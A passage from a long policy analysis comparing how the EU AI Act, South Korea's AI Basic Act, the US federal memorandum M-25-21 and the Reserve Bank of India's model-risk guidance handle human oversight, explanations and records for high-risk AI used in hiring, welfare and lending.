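Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar means.

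The parcel company's recruiter could have all these abilities and still miss most of the tool's mistakes. If the recruiter opens only the 100 highest-scoring applications, they may notice someone who scored too high but will never find someone who scored too low. Reading the other 1,100 for three minutes each would take 55 hours. Reading a random 100 of them would take five hours and give a fair idea of whether the tool was scoring good applicants too low. Article 14 does not expressly require either review, and it is unclear whether "effectively" implies one of them.

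Few laws name a psychological tendency, as the AI Act does with automation bias. The Act requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" that they may over-rely on the system, and a provider might comply with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a recruiter can know all about automation bias and still agree with every score. Whether awareness improves decisions at all is an empirical question.

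This duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what makes people over-rely on a system. A warning about automation bias would have done little in Telangana, where officials had to justify their decisions only when they overruled the software.

Regulators will also find the duty hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and tests of how well people oversee a system. Checklists are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, while tests require more resources and depend on the setting. At the parcel company, a tester could insert twenty applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the recruiter corrects. The result would be of little use to another employer whose recruiters had half as much time.

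Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider can put an override button on the screen, but only the parcel company can give its recruiter the time and authority to use it without asking a manager. If an applicant complains, the provider can blame the recruiter's lack of training, while the parcel company can blame the provider for not giving reasons for the score. The Omnibus weakened the related duty on AI literacy but kept the requirement that overseers be competent. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

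The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It does not apply to a passport gate, because *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (Springlex) excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

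Having the two reviewers check a match separately matters as much as having two of them. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, both would accept only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it nine times out of ten, both would accept 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), almost as many as one reviewer alone.

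EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover most of the important cases.

### The employer and the applicant

Once the parcel company starts using the tool, Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, monitor how the tool performs, and make sure that the data it controls is relevant and representative. If the tool appears to put people at risk, the company must suspend it and report it. The company must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide on their applications.

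The company does not have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 places that duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that chose its supervisors with the same tool would have to describe how and how often it would use the tool, whom the tool could affect and harm, how people would oversee it, and what would happen if something went wrong, including how applicants could complain. The council would send the results to the market surveillance authority and put a summary in the EU database. The Omnibus allows it to reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. Singling out public bodies makes sense for welfare, since a refused family cannot go to another provider, but less sense for hiring, since private employers make most of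 the decisions.

A rejected job applicant can ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions based on the output of nearly all Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A useful answer would be that the applicant scored 41, that a four-year gap in employment lowered the score the most, and that nobody opened the CV. But an employer might argue that "insufficient relevant experience" covers the main elements, and that answer would be of little help to the applicant. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR's rights over automated decisions remain in place.

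### What the technical standards will decide

The Act leaves many of these questions, such as what a log must contain and how to test oversight, to technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Most providers will probably treat the standards as binding.

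By early December 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, had taken effect. It covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures for complying with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Even an excellent procedure for designing human oversight can produce oversight that does not work.

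The standards on the requirements themselves are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May. The German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that the part on human oversight followed in August, with comments due by 7 October. DIN lists clauses that address several of the gaps in Article 14, covering overloaded overseers, systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time, the independence of biometric reviewers from each other, and testing for automation bias. The Act itself requires only awareness of automation bias, so the testing clause, if it survives, will give regulators something to measure.

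CEN and CENELEC made an exceptional decision in October 2025 to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and that the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of the comment stage to legal effect. At that pace, the standard on human oversight would be ready around August 2027, four months before providers need it, though it might leave known objections for a second edition.

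### The Digital Omnibus and its critics

Missing standards were the main reason for the delay. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that applying the rules anyway could greatly increase companies' costs. It first planned for the duties to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They adopted the amendment in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems had been due to start.

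| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postpones only the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The right probably helps nobody yet, because it depends on the postponed classification rules and because Article 111 exempts companies from the Act's high-risk provisions for any system that was on the market before the new date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

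Under Article 111, if the software company sells its hiring tool to a single customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to others after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. A provider with a doubtful product therefore has a reason to sell it early and avoid changing it. Products built on the newest AI models will probably change too often to stay exempt for long, but a simple scoring model can stay in use for many years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

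Civil society groups opposed the changes from the start. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations signed an open letter against the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, and called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a year later civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

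The delay leaves applicants, borrowers and welfare claimants without the new protections for sixteen more months, while the systems used to assess them keep running. Lawmakers could have let some duties start on time, because an employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI or to keep the system's logs for six months. The Commission has a point about the duty of effective oversight, which may produce little but paperwork if nobody knows how to test it.

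Critics also object to how the standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee that drafts them. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the Commission's handling of a process it considered insufficiently transparent and inclusive. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission on 27 November to improve transparency in the standards bodies' work. An applicant who wants to read the draft on human oversight has to pay DIN at least 105.20 euros.

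## South Korean and US federal rules for "high-impact AI"

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years ahead of the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems. It sets duties for "high-impact AI", and the US government uses the same term in a memorandum on how federal agencies must manage their own systems. The two texts define it differently, so a system can be high-impact in one country and not in the other.

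### Which systems the Korean Act covers

The Act covers AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights, but only in ten listed areas. These are energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren, and decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add areas by decree, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Coverage depends on how an organisation uses the AI rather than on its industry. Lee Keun-woo (2026), a lawyer writing in Korean for iNews24, gives the example of a car parts maker that falls under the Act because it screens job applicants with AI.

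An AI system is high-impact only if it has a listed use and its effect is serious enough. According to the law firm BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), the draft guidelines based seriousness on the nature of the rights at stake and how much the AI increases the risk to them. An operator (the Act's term for a company or public body that provides AI or services based on it) could also consider the system's benefits and social acceptability. Lee lists the factors as the reach, severity and frequency of the risk, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much people actually intervene. Software that corrects spelling in CVs would not be high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably would be.

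The operator has to make this assessment before it offers the service. Lee advises operators that conclude their system is not high-impact to keep a record of their reasons, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked. An operator that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, to decide. It submits a description of the product and the training data, and Lee says the decision takes considerable time. A free support desk gives advice but does not rule on cases.

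Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times that the desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the Act's transparency duties, and that companies were still confused about what counts as high-impact. The public agency that handles high-impact AI has eight people assigned to the work, all of whom have other duties. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) of iNews24 reported from a parliamentary audit in October that the agency's plan puts this work at about 30 per cent. If that means 30 per cent of each person's time, the country has the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff for it.

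### What a human decision-maker changes

A company cannot escape the Act just by having an employee make the final decision. Lee thinks that an employee's approval would hardly take a system out of the high-impact class if the employee simply copies the AI's ranking, and that a screen with only an "approve" button would be evidence that the review was a formality. When an employee considers a score alongside other factors, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, told a forum in November that the criteria for this need to be clearer (Kim Dong-won, 2026, ZDNet Korea, in Korean).

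Real human involvement still makes a company's system less likely to be classed as high-impact. This gives the company a reason to hire reviewers who examine each case properly, as a regulator would want, but also a reason to describe a light review as a thorough one. The ministry will not see that description unless it investigates or the company asks for a ruling.

Once its system is outside the class, even an honest company no longer has to explain results or keep the documents that Article 34 requires, so it becomes harder to find out later whether the reviewers are still reviewing. Under the test, human oversight partly substitutes for explanations and records, but a reviewer needs both to do the job well. It would be safer to classify a system by the decision it feeds into, and to let good human review reduce the operator's duties without removing them entirely.

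### The Article 34 duties

An operator of high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the service relies on it. Article 34 adds five main duties: a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and documents showing what the operator did. The explanation must cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, as far as technically possible. This qualifier leaves a loophole for models that are hard to explain, as does a similar one in India's guidelines.

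The decree lets outsiders check some of this. The operator must publish the main points of its first three plans, on its website or at its offices, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system, but it can leave out trade secrets. It must keep its documents for five years, whereas the EU requires only six months for logs. Under these rules, someone like Bismillah Bee in Hyderabad would have had a named person to call, and the file would still have existed when she found out who owned the car.

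Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's non-binding *Guidelines on the Responsibilities of High-Impact AI Operators*, an existing employee can oversee the system without watching it around the clock, provided that the employee has clear authority and criteria for intervening immediately when something goes wrong. The guidelines call for a detailed explanation of results that seriously affect someone's rights, but allow a general description of the system for minor ones. Users should also have a way to object, for example by having a human expert review the decision.

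A company that buys a system and doesn't significantly change it can rely on the developer's measures for risk, explanation and user protection, but must provide its own human oversight and records. This is sensible, because only the developer knows what went into the model and only the buyer knows how its staff use the output.

The duty to assess effects on basic rights is weaker, because Article 35 only requires operators to "endeavour" to do so. However, the ministry's *AI Impact Assessment Guideline* (2026) explains that public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. A supplier that wants government contracts therefore has a commercial reason to do an assessment.

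### The gap around in-house systems

The Act may not cover some of the decisions it seems to have been written for. It defines an operator as someone who develops and provides AI, or who offers AI products or services using AI that a developer provided. A bank that builds its own credit model provides its customers with loans, not AI. Kang warned that such a bank could argue it is neither, and so need not even tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not claim that it is correct.

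Critics of the draft decree had raised a similar problem. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, the draft treated hospitals, employers and banks that use AI to diagnose patients, hire staff and assess loans as "users" of someone else's product, with no duty to explain anything. On that reading, the seller of a hiring tool must tell the employer that the tool contains AI, but nobody has to tell the applicant. The Act calls someone in the applicant's position an "affected person", but the advance notice goes to users.

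Business groups fear that the law covers too much. One large federation complained in October that in-house AI faces the same rules as AI for customers, Park Dong-hae (2026) reported in the newspaper Busan Ilbo. Since lawyers worry that the law may cover too little, its wording probably needs work. For borrowers and job applicants, the wording is the most important thing to fix because every other protection depends on it.

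### Fines on hold

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), for breaches such as failing to give the advance notice. The duties apply, but the government suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, so there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

The suspension of fines ends in January 2027. On 8 December Kim Si-so (2026) reported in Electronic Times that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked for an extension because the detailed standards for high-impact operators were still not final. In a survey of 101 startups published in January, only 2 per cent had a plan and were preparing to comply. The government hopes to finish revising its guidelines in January but has given itself until the middle of the year, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). Fines could therefore begin before companies have the new criteria. Postponing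 fines for unclear cases would be reasonable, but a company that ranks job applicants by score can tell that it is covered without new guidelines.

### The US memorandum and its minimum practices

The US government's rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it on 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for systems affecting rights and systems affecting safety (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

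Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, on access to things like credit, work or government services, on health and safety, or on critical infrastructure. A system can qualify with or without human oversight. Fifteen categories of use are presumed high-impact, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police and decisions on benefits. An official who thinks a system in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

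Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. They test the system before use. If a supplier will not share the code, they feed it test cases and study the output.
2. They assess its likely impact, including its costs, data and effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop it reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. They monitor it for errors and harm after launch.
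4. They train its operators to interpret and act on the output.
5. They provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage if something goes wrong.
6. They give people access to a timely human review and an appeal, "when appropriate".
7. They let users and the public give feedback.

The first practice would have been useful in Telangana, where outsiders could neither see the code nor afford to test the product. The sixth practice is more concrete than anything in the text of Article 34. But there is no duty to give individuals reasons, and an appeal is less useful to someone who does not know what to dispute.

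Agencies can skip the practices for small, short pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out when possible. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

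### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that month for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields in its public inventory for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, and had withdrawn four others. Those entries don't show how good the testing was. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact systems.

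Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about a person. But reclassifying a system takes far less work than testing it, which may be why waivers were so rare. FedScoop mentions only one in use. The Department of Energy had granted it for a document search tool that did not need a waiver, because the department classed the tool as not high-impact.

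The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published updated inventories. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than fifty days, but the department had a year's notice, and many of the practices date back to the 2024 memorandum. Because it missed the deadline, the public could not tell whether its systems had safeguards.

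The memorandum remained in force in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a think-tank, treats it as current guidance and has found that agencies and suppliers struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase to carry out the assessments.

### One fraud score under both sets of rules

Suppose a government office pays rent support to 200,000 households and buys a model that scores each one from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. About 2,000 households a month score above 80. Ten investigators, each working 140 hours a month, decide whether to stop the payments, so they have 42 minutes per household.

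In South Korea, the score is used in a listed area, public services, and losing rent support is serious. The office could argue that 42 minutes per household is real human involvement, so the system is not high-impact. That argument will be much weaker if the office later lowers the threshold and 8,000 households score above it, because investigators will then have ten and a half minutes per household. But the Act requires the office to check whether the system is high-impact before the service begins, when the caseload is only a forecast.

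In the United States, fraud detection in government services is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The office could still argue that its system is not high-impact because the investigators' findings, not the score, are the principal basis for stopping a payment. Human involvement therefore matters here too, despite the memorandum's wording. Unlike the Korean office, the American one has to overcome a presumption and publish a summary of its reasons. Either office would have little basis for arguing that its system is not high-impact if it froze payments automatically at a score of 80 and investigated afterwards.

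If the system is covered, a household whose payments stop gets different things in each country:

| | South Korea | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | For "users", who may not include the household | No individual notice; the system appears in a public inventory |
| Reasons | Main criteria, so far as technically possible | No duty in the memorandum |
| Human review | An objection procedure, under non-binding guidelines | Timely review and appeal, when appropriate |
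| Records | Kept for five years | Impact assessment; traceability where possible |
| If the office does not comply | Fines, suspended until January 2027 | The office must stop using the system |

The entries in the Korean column depend on the office being an operator. The Act's definition includes public bodies, but the office could argue, like the bank, that it provides rent support rather than AI. The company that sold it the model could not make that argument and would have its own duties. In the United States, the seller has only the duties that the office writes into the contract, and the memorandum would not cover a private lender that used the same score.

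The American household could not enforce the memorandum either, because Vought specified that it creates no rights for the public. Congress requires OMB to issue such a memorandum but lets it decide most of the content and replace the memorandum at any time, as it did in 2025. Changing the Korean Act requires a vote in parliament. Ahn Se-jun (2026) of iNews24 reports that members introduced nine amendments in six weeks last summer, including one that would classify AI that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact.

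The American remedy is harsher on paper. An office that has to switch off a fraud model loses whatever the model was saving, while the largest Korean fine is probably less than one investigator's annual salary. But each US agency decides for itself whether it has complied, and OMB, which oversees the agencies, is part of the same administration.

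## The Reserve Bank of India's guidance on models used by banks

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, supervises the banks that decide on loans like the shopkeeper's. On 3 December 2026 it issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI. Unlike India's national AI guidelines, which state principles, this guidance assigns tasks to particular people inside a bank.

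According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), banks are accountable for every model they use, must have each one independently validated and assigned a risk tier, and need staff who can override it or shut it down. The detail on explainability, record-keeping and internal checks comes from the June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). The final wording may differ.

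### The survey behind the guidance

In August 2024, the Reserve Bank first proposed rules that covered only credit models. A year later, its committee on the "responsible and ethical enablement" of AI, known as FREE-AI, published a report containing seven sutras, which the national guidelines adapted. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI invites public comments on the draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles’* (2026) presents the new guidance as following from both the proposal and the report, now that lenders use models for far more than credit.

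The FREE-AI report included a survey of 612 banks and other financial firms, of which 127, about 21 per cent, were using or developing AI. Customer support and credit underwriting were among the most common uses. Of the 127 firms, only 15 per cent used tools to interpret their models, 18 per cent kept audit logs and 28 per cent had a human in the loop. The 15 per cent figure may overstate the problem, because many of the firms used simple rule-based systems that do not need interpretation tools. The lack of audit logs is harder to excuse, because simple systems also need a record of their decisions.

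The committee made 26 recommendations, including a board-approved AI policy, an inventory of AI systems and regular audits. It also wanted supervisors to be lenient about a firm's first AI error if the firm had proper safeguards. Leniency could encourage firms to report their errors, but it doesn't help customers harmed by those errors.

### Proposal, inventory and risk tier

If the shopkeeper's bank wants to replace its credit model with a more complex one based on machine learning, under the draft it should first write down why it wants the model and what it will use it for, and weigh the benefits against drawbacks such as unfairness. Its reason might be that AI can approve loans humans would have turned down, which the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, gave in August as a reason for using AI (TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*).

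The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a register of all its models, including those in development and those it has retired. The entry lists the model's owner, developers, validators and approvers, as well as its risk tier, intended use and the other models it depends on. The bank should not use any model missing from the inventory.

The guidance defines "model" very broadly. The term covers a spreadsheet that calculates a borrower's interest rate from a credit score and the value of the collateral, as well as "decision-based rules" that materially affect decisions. The EU's AI Act would probably not cover either. The guidance also applies to credit bureaus, and the software that put someone else's missed repayment in the shopkeeper's file would probably count as a model. If so, the bureau should have had it validated.

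The risk tier depends on how material the model is to the bank and to consumers, how complex it is and, for AI, how much the bank relies on it and how much autonomy it has. Under the draft, banks should not let a low rating on one factor offset a high rating on another. If the bank rated the new model 5 out of 5 for materiality, 2 for complexity and, because an officer signs every refusal, 2 for autonomy, the average would be 3. That would suggest a medium tier, which needs no approval from the board's risk committee. The bank could comply by letting the highest rating decide the tier instead.

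This is a better approach than South Korea's, where human involvement can take a system out of the high-impact class. An Indian bank can't use an officer's signature to reclassify an important credit model as minor. But it chooses its own rating scale, so a bank that wants to keep a model away from the committee could still rate its materiality as 3.

### Validation and the three lines of defence

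Before a bank uses a model, people who did not build it and do not own or use it should validate it. They assess its data, assumptions, design and performance, and whether it suits the intended use. They repeat the validation after launch, after modifications and at intervals the bank sets.

One basic test compares predicted defaults with real ones. If the new model gives each of 2,000 past borrowers a 10 per cent probability of default, about 200 of them should have defaulted. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 227. If 280 defaulted, the model underestimates risk and the developers need to revise it.

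This test can't show whether the bank refuses the right people, because it covers only the borrowers the bank accepted. To find out, the bank could lend to a small random share of applicants just above its limit, which the draft does not call for. The test would also miss the shopkeeper's problem, since a few mixed-up credit files hardly change an average. To catch such errors, a validator would have to sample a few hundred files and check that every entry belonged to the right person.

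The validators are part of what banks call the three lines of defence. The first line is the model's owner, here the lending department, which is responsible for the model in daily use. The second is an independent unit for model risk and validation. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two. For example, the lending department might notice that several customers were disputing records of missed repayments when they had never missed any. The validation unit could then test how the bureau matches names, and the auditors could ask why nobody had tested this earlier.

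All three lines work for the bank, and they have more reason to look for bad loans than for wrongful refusals. A default appears in the accounts as a loss, but nothing there shows that a shopkeeper who was refused a loan would have repaid it. A bank could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and still learn very little about its wrongful refusals.

### Approval, changes and retirement

Under the draft, the board's risk management committee reviews the validation report for each high-tier model and decides whether the bank may use it. The committee also has closer oversight of every model bought from a vendor, whatever its tier. If a bank had 60 high-tier or vendor models and its committee met four times a year, reviewing each model annually would mean covering 15 per meeting, in addition to other business. Directors with that workload may approve models with little scrutiny.

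After approval, the bank checks that the live system reproduces its test results, then monitors it. It should look for drift, when applicants, or the link between their circumstances and default, differ from those in the training data. A model trained on data from years of good harvests may badly underestimate defaults after a drought.

The bank logs every change, version and approval, and assesses the impact of a change before making it. A material change requires new validation and approval, but the bank decides what counts as material. If it sets the threshold at changes that alter 5 per cent of decisions, ten updates that each alter 1 per cent could together alter nearly 10 per cent without anyone validating the model again. The bank can avoid this by comparing each update with the last validated version instead of the version immediately before it.

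The draft requires the bank to keep the model and its documentation in the inventory for at least ten years after retiring it. If the shopkeeper complains six months after the switch to a newer model, the bank can still show who approved the old one and how it performed in tests. But the draft sets no retention period for each applicant's inputs and score, so the bank may be unable to show how the model arrived at 24 per cent. The EU's retention rules have a similar weakness.

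### Explainability thresholds and compensating controls

Under the draft, each bank decides how explainable its AI models must be. It sets thresholds according to what each business process requires, with higher ones for models that it relies on for material decisions or that significantly affect customers. A general description might be enough for a model that sorts incoming email, but for a loan refusal the bank might require the two factors that most raised the applicant's estimated risk, in terms an officer can check against the file.

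A bank may still use a model that cannot be fully explained if it adds compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for the missing explanation. The draft lists several kinds, which would affect the shopkeeper very differently.

| Control | What the bank might do | Effect on the shopkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra validation and testing | Try the model on more past loans and on unusual applications | Probably none, because the fault is in one credit file |
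| Corroboration of outputs before use | Have an officer check a bank statement before each refusal | Could expose the false missed repayment in time |
| More frequent validation and constant monitoring | Compare predicted and actual defaults every month | None, unless the bank also tracks disputed refusals |
| Limits on use | Let the model approve loans, but send all other applications to an officer | Stops the bank refusing on the model's estimate alone |

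The national guidelines excuse a bank from giving explanations that are not technically feasible. The Reserve Bank's approach at least attaches extra work to an opaque model, which may persuade some banks to choose a simpler one. The flexibility also makes sense for some uses. A model that blocks stolen cards has to act within seconds, and a detailed explanation of how it works could help thieves avoid it.

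The rule is too loose for loan refusals. A bank can avoid compensating controls altogether by setting its threshold low enough. A bank that does need them can choose extra testing, which may well be cheaper than paying officers to check bank statements. Testing can show that a model is right on average, but a wrongly refused customer needs someone to find the mistake in their file. The Reserve Bank could fix this by requiring corroboration or a limit on use whenever a bank can't explain why its model refused a customer.

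### Override, shutdown and tired reviewers

The oversight rule applies to all AI models, including those that make decisions automatically. The draft lets a bank choose a human in the loop, a human on the loop or another arrangement, but the bank should be able to override, suspend or deactivate the model. People should also periodically review the model's outputs and decisions for anomalies.

Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that no AI model should run unless the bank can shut it down immediately when it produces harmful or erroneous outputs. In practice, a bank will only switch off a model it can manage without. If the model handles 2,000 applications a day and the bank's ten loan officers can each handle 30, shutting it down leaves 1,700 people a day without an answer. The business continuity section of the RBI's draft guidance therefore matters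 as much as the switch. It calls for a fallback, such as manual work or a substitute model. The bank's old credit model might serve if the bank has maintained it.

The draft tells banks to consider automation bias, over-reliance on models and decision fatigue (the decline in people's judgement after many decisions in a row). EconoTimes reports that all three are in the final guidance. Having to "consider" these risks is a weak requirement, but the draft also calls for banks to review their record of overrides, incidents and near misses, which could reveal a problem. If officers override 8 per cent of refusals in the morning and 2 per cent in the late afternoon, on similar applications, they are probably getting tired. The bank could then shorten their shifts or give them fewer cases.

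Overseers should also have enough expertise to challenge or escalate an output. The draft does not specify how much time they should have for each case, which may matter more than their expertise.

### Validating a model the vendor will not disclose

Many banks buy their models but remain accountable for the results. A vendor's certificate does not replace the bank's own validation. Under the draft, the contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit it. Nobody outside Telangana's government had comparable access to Samagra Vedika.

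If the vendor still discloses too little, the bank should identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model. The bank can also test the model without seeing the code. It can run its own past loans through the model and compare the scores with how the loans turned out. It can submit the same application twice, with only the postcode changed, to see whether the score differs. It can also resubmit the same 1,000 invented applications every week to see whether their scores shift, which would reveal an update the vendor did not announce.

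These tests can't show whether the vendor had the right to use its training data, or how the model will treat kinds of applicants the bank didn't think to test. The bank's past loans may also have been in the training data, which would make the model look better than it is. A large bank can refuse to sign until the vendor discloses more, but a rural co-operative bank probably can't, and it has fewer people who could run the tests. The draft tells banks to consider the risk of depending on a handful of AI providers, but no single bank can do much about that risk.

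### What the guidance obliges a bank to do

The Reserve Bank of India's 2024 proposal, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, had more legal force than the 2026 draft. It stated that lenders "shall" adopt the principles, would have given them six months to validate their existing models, and cited the Reserve Bank's statutory powers to issue instructions. The 2026 draft mostly uses "should" and is "intended to assist" lenders, and the Reserve Bank's binding directions override it wherever the two conflict.

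The Reserve Bank may have chosen guidance over binding rules because the scope is wider. *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), from the data security industry body DSCI, welcomes the draft and notes that it covers all financial quantitative and statistical models, although its most critical provisions are about AI. A binding duty to validate every spreadsheet that affects an interest rate would be a heavy burden for a small co-operative bank. However, the Reserve Bank could have kept binding rules for high-tier models and made the rest advisory.

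Banks are unlikely to ignore the guidance, because inspectors can ask for the model inventory and validation reports, and the Reserve Bank can issue binding directions if lenders neglect it. But the Reserve Bank would probably struggle to fine a bank just for not following a recommendation, and a borrower could hardly sue over it.

The draft gives the shopkeeper no right to reasons for a refusal. It says that banks should not use "any model that harms consumer", which is too vague to enforce because every refusal harms somebody. It also extends banks' complaints procedures to consumer-facing models. Customers who deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, should be told that it is AI and be able to switch to a person. That rule does not clearly cover a scoring model working in the background.

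Older rules are more useful than the new guidance to someone refused a loan because of a false entry in their credit record. In 2007, the Reserve Bank's fair practices code required banks to give the main reasons for refusing any loan in writing, whatever its size. A 2005 law lets applicants ask the bank for a copy of the credit information it obtained about them, where they could find the false entry. The new guidance could support the code, because a bank can't honestly state its main reasons if it can't determine them from its model. The Reserve Bank would only have to say that any explainability threshold for credit models must be high enough for banks to comply with the code.

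### AI agents

The June draft does not mention AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of just producing a score or a recommendation. Its definition of a model is probably broad enough to include them, and an agent's autonomy would push it into a higher tier. But the controls suit systems whose outputs a person can review before they have much effect. If an agent moved a customer's money by mistake, a periodic review might find the error only after the transfer.

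Reserve Bank deputy governor Swaminathan J. raised the problem in a speech published on 7 December, asking how a bank could tell a payment the customer had authorised from one that an agent made with the customer's credentials but against their wishes (IANS, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks*, 2026). The guidance allows for further requirements on AI, but EconoTimes notes that they have no timetable.

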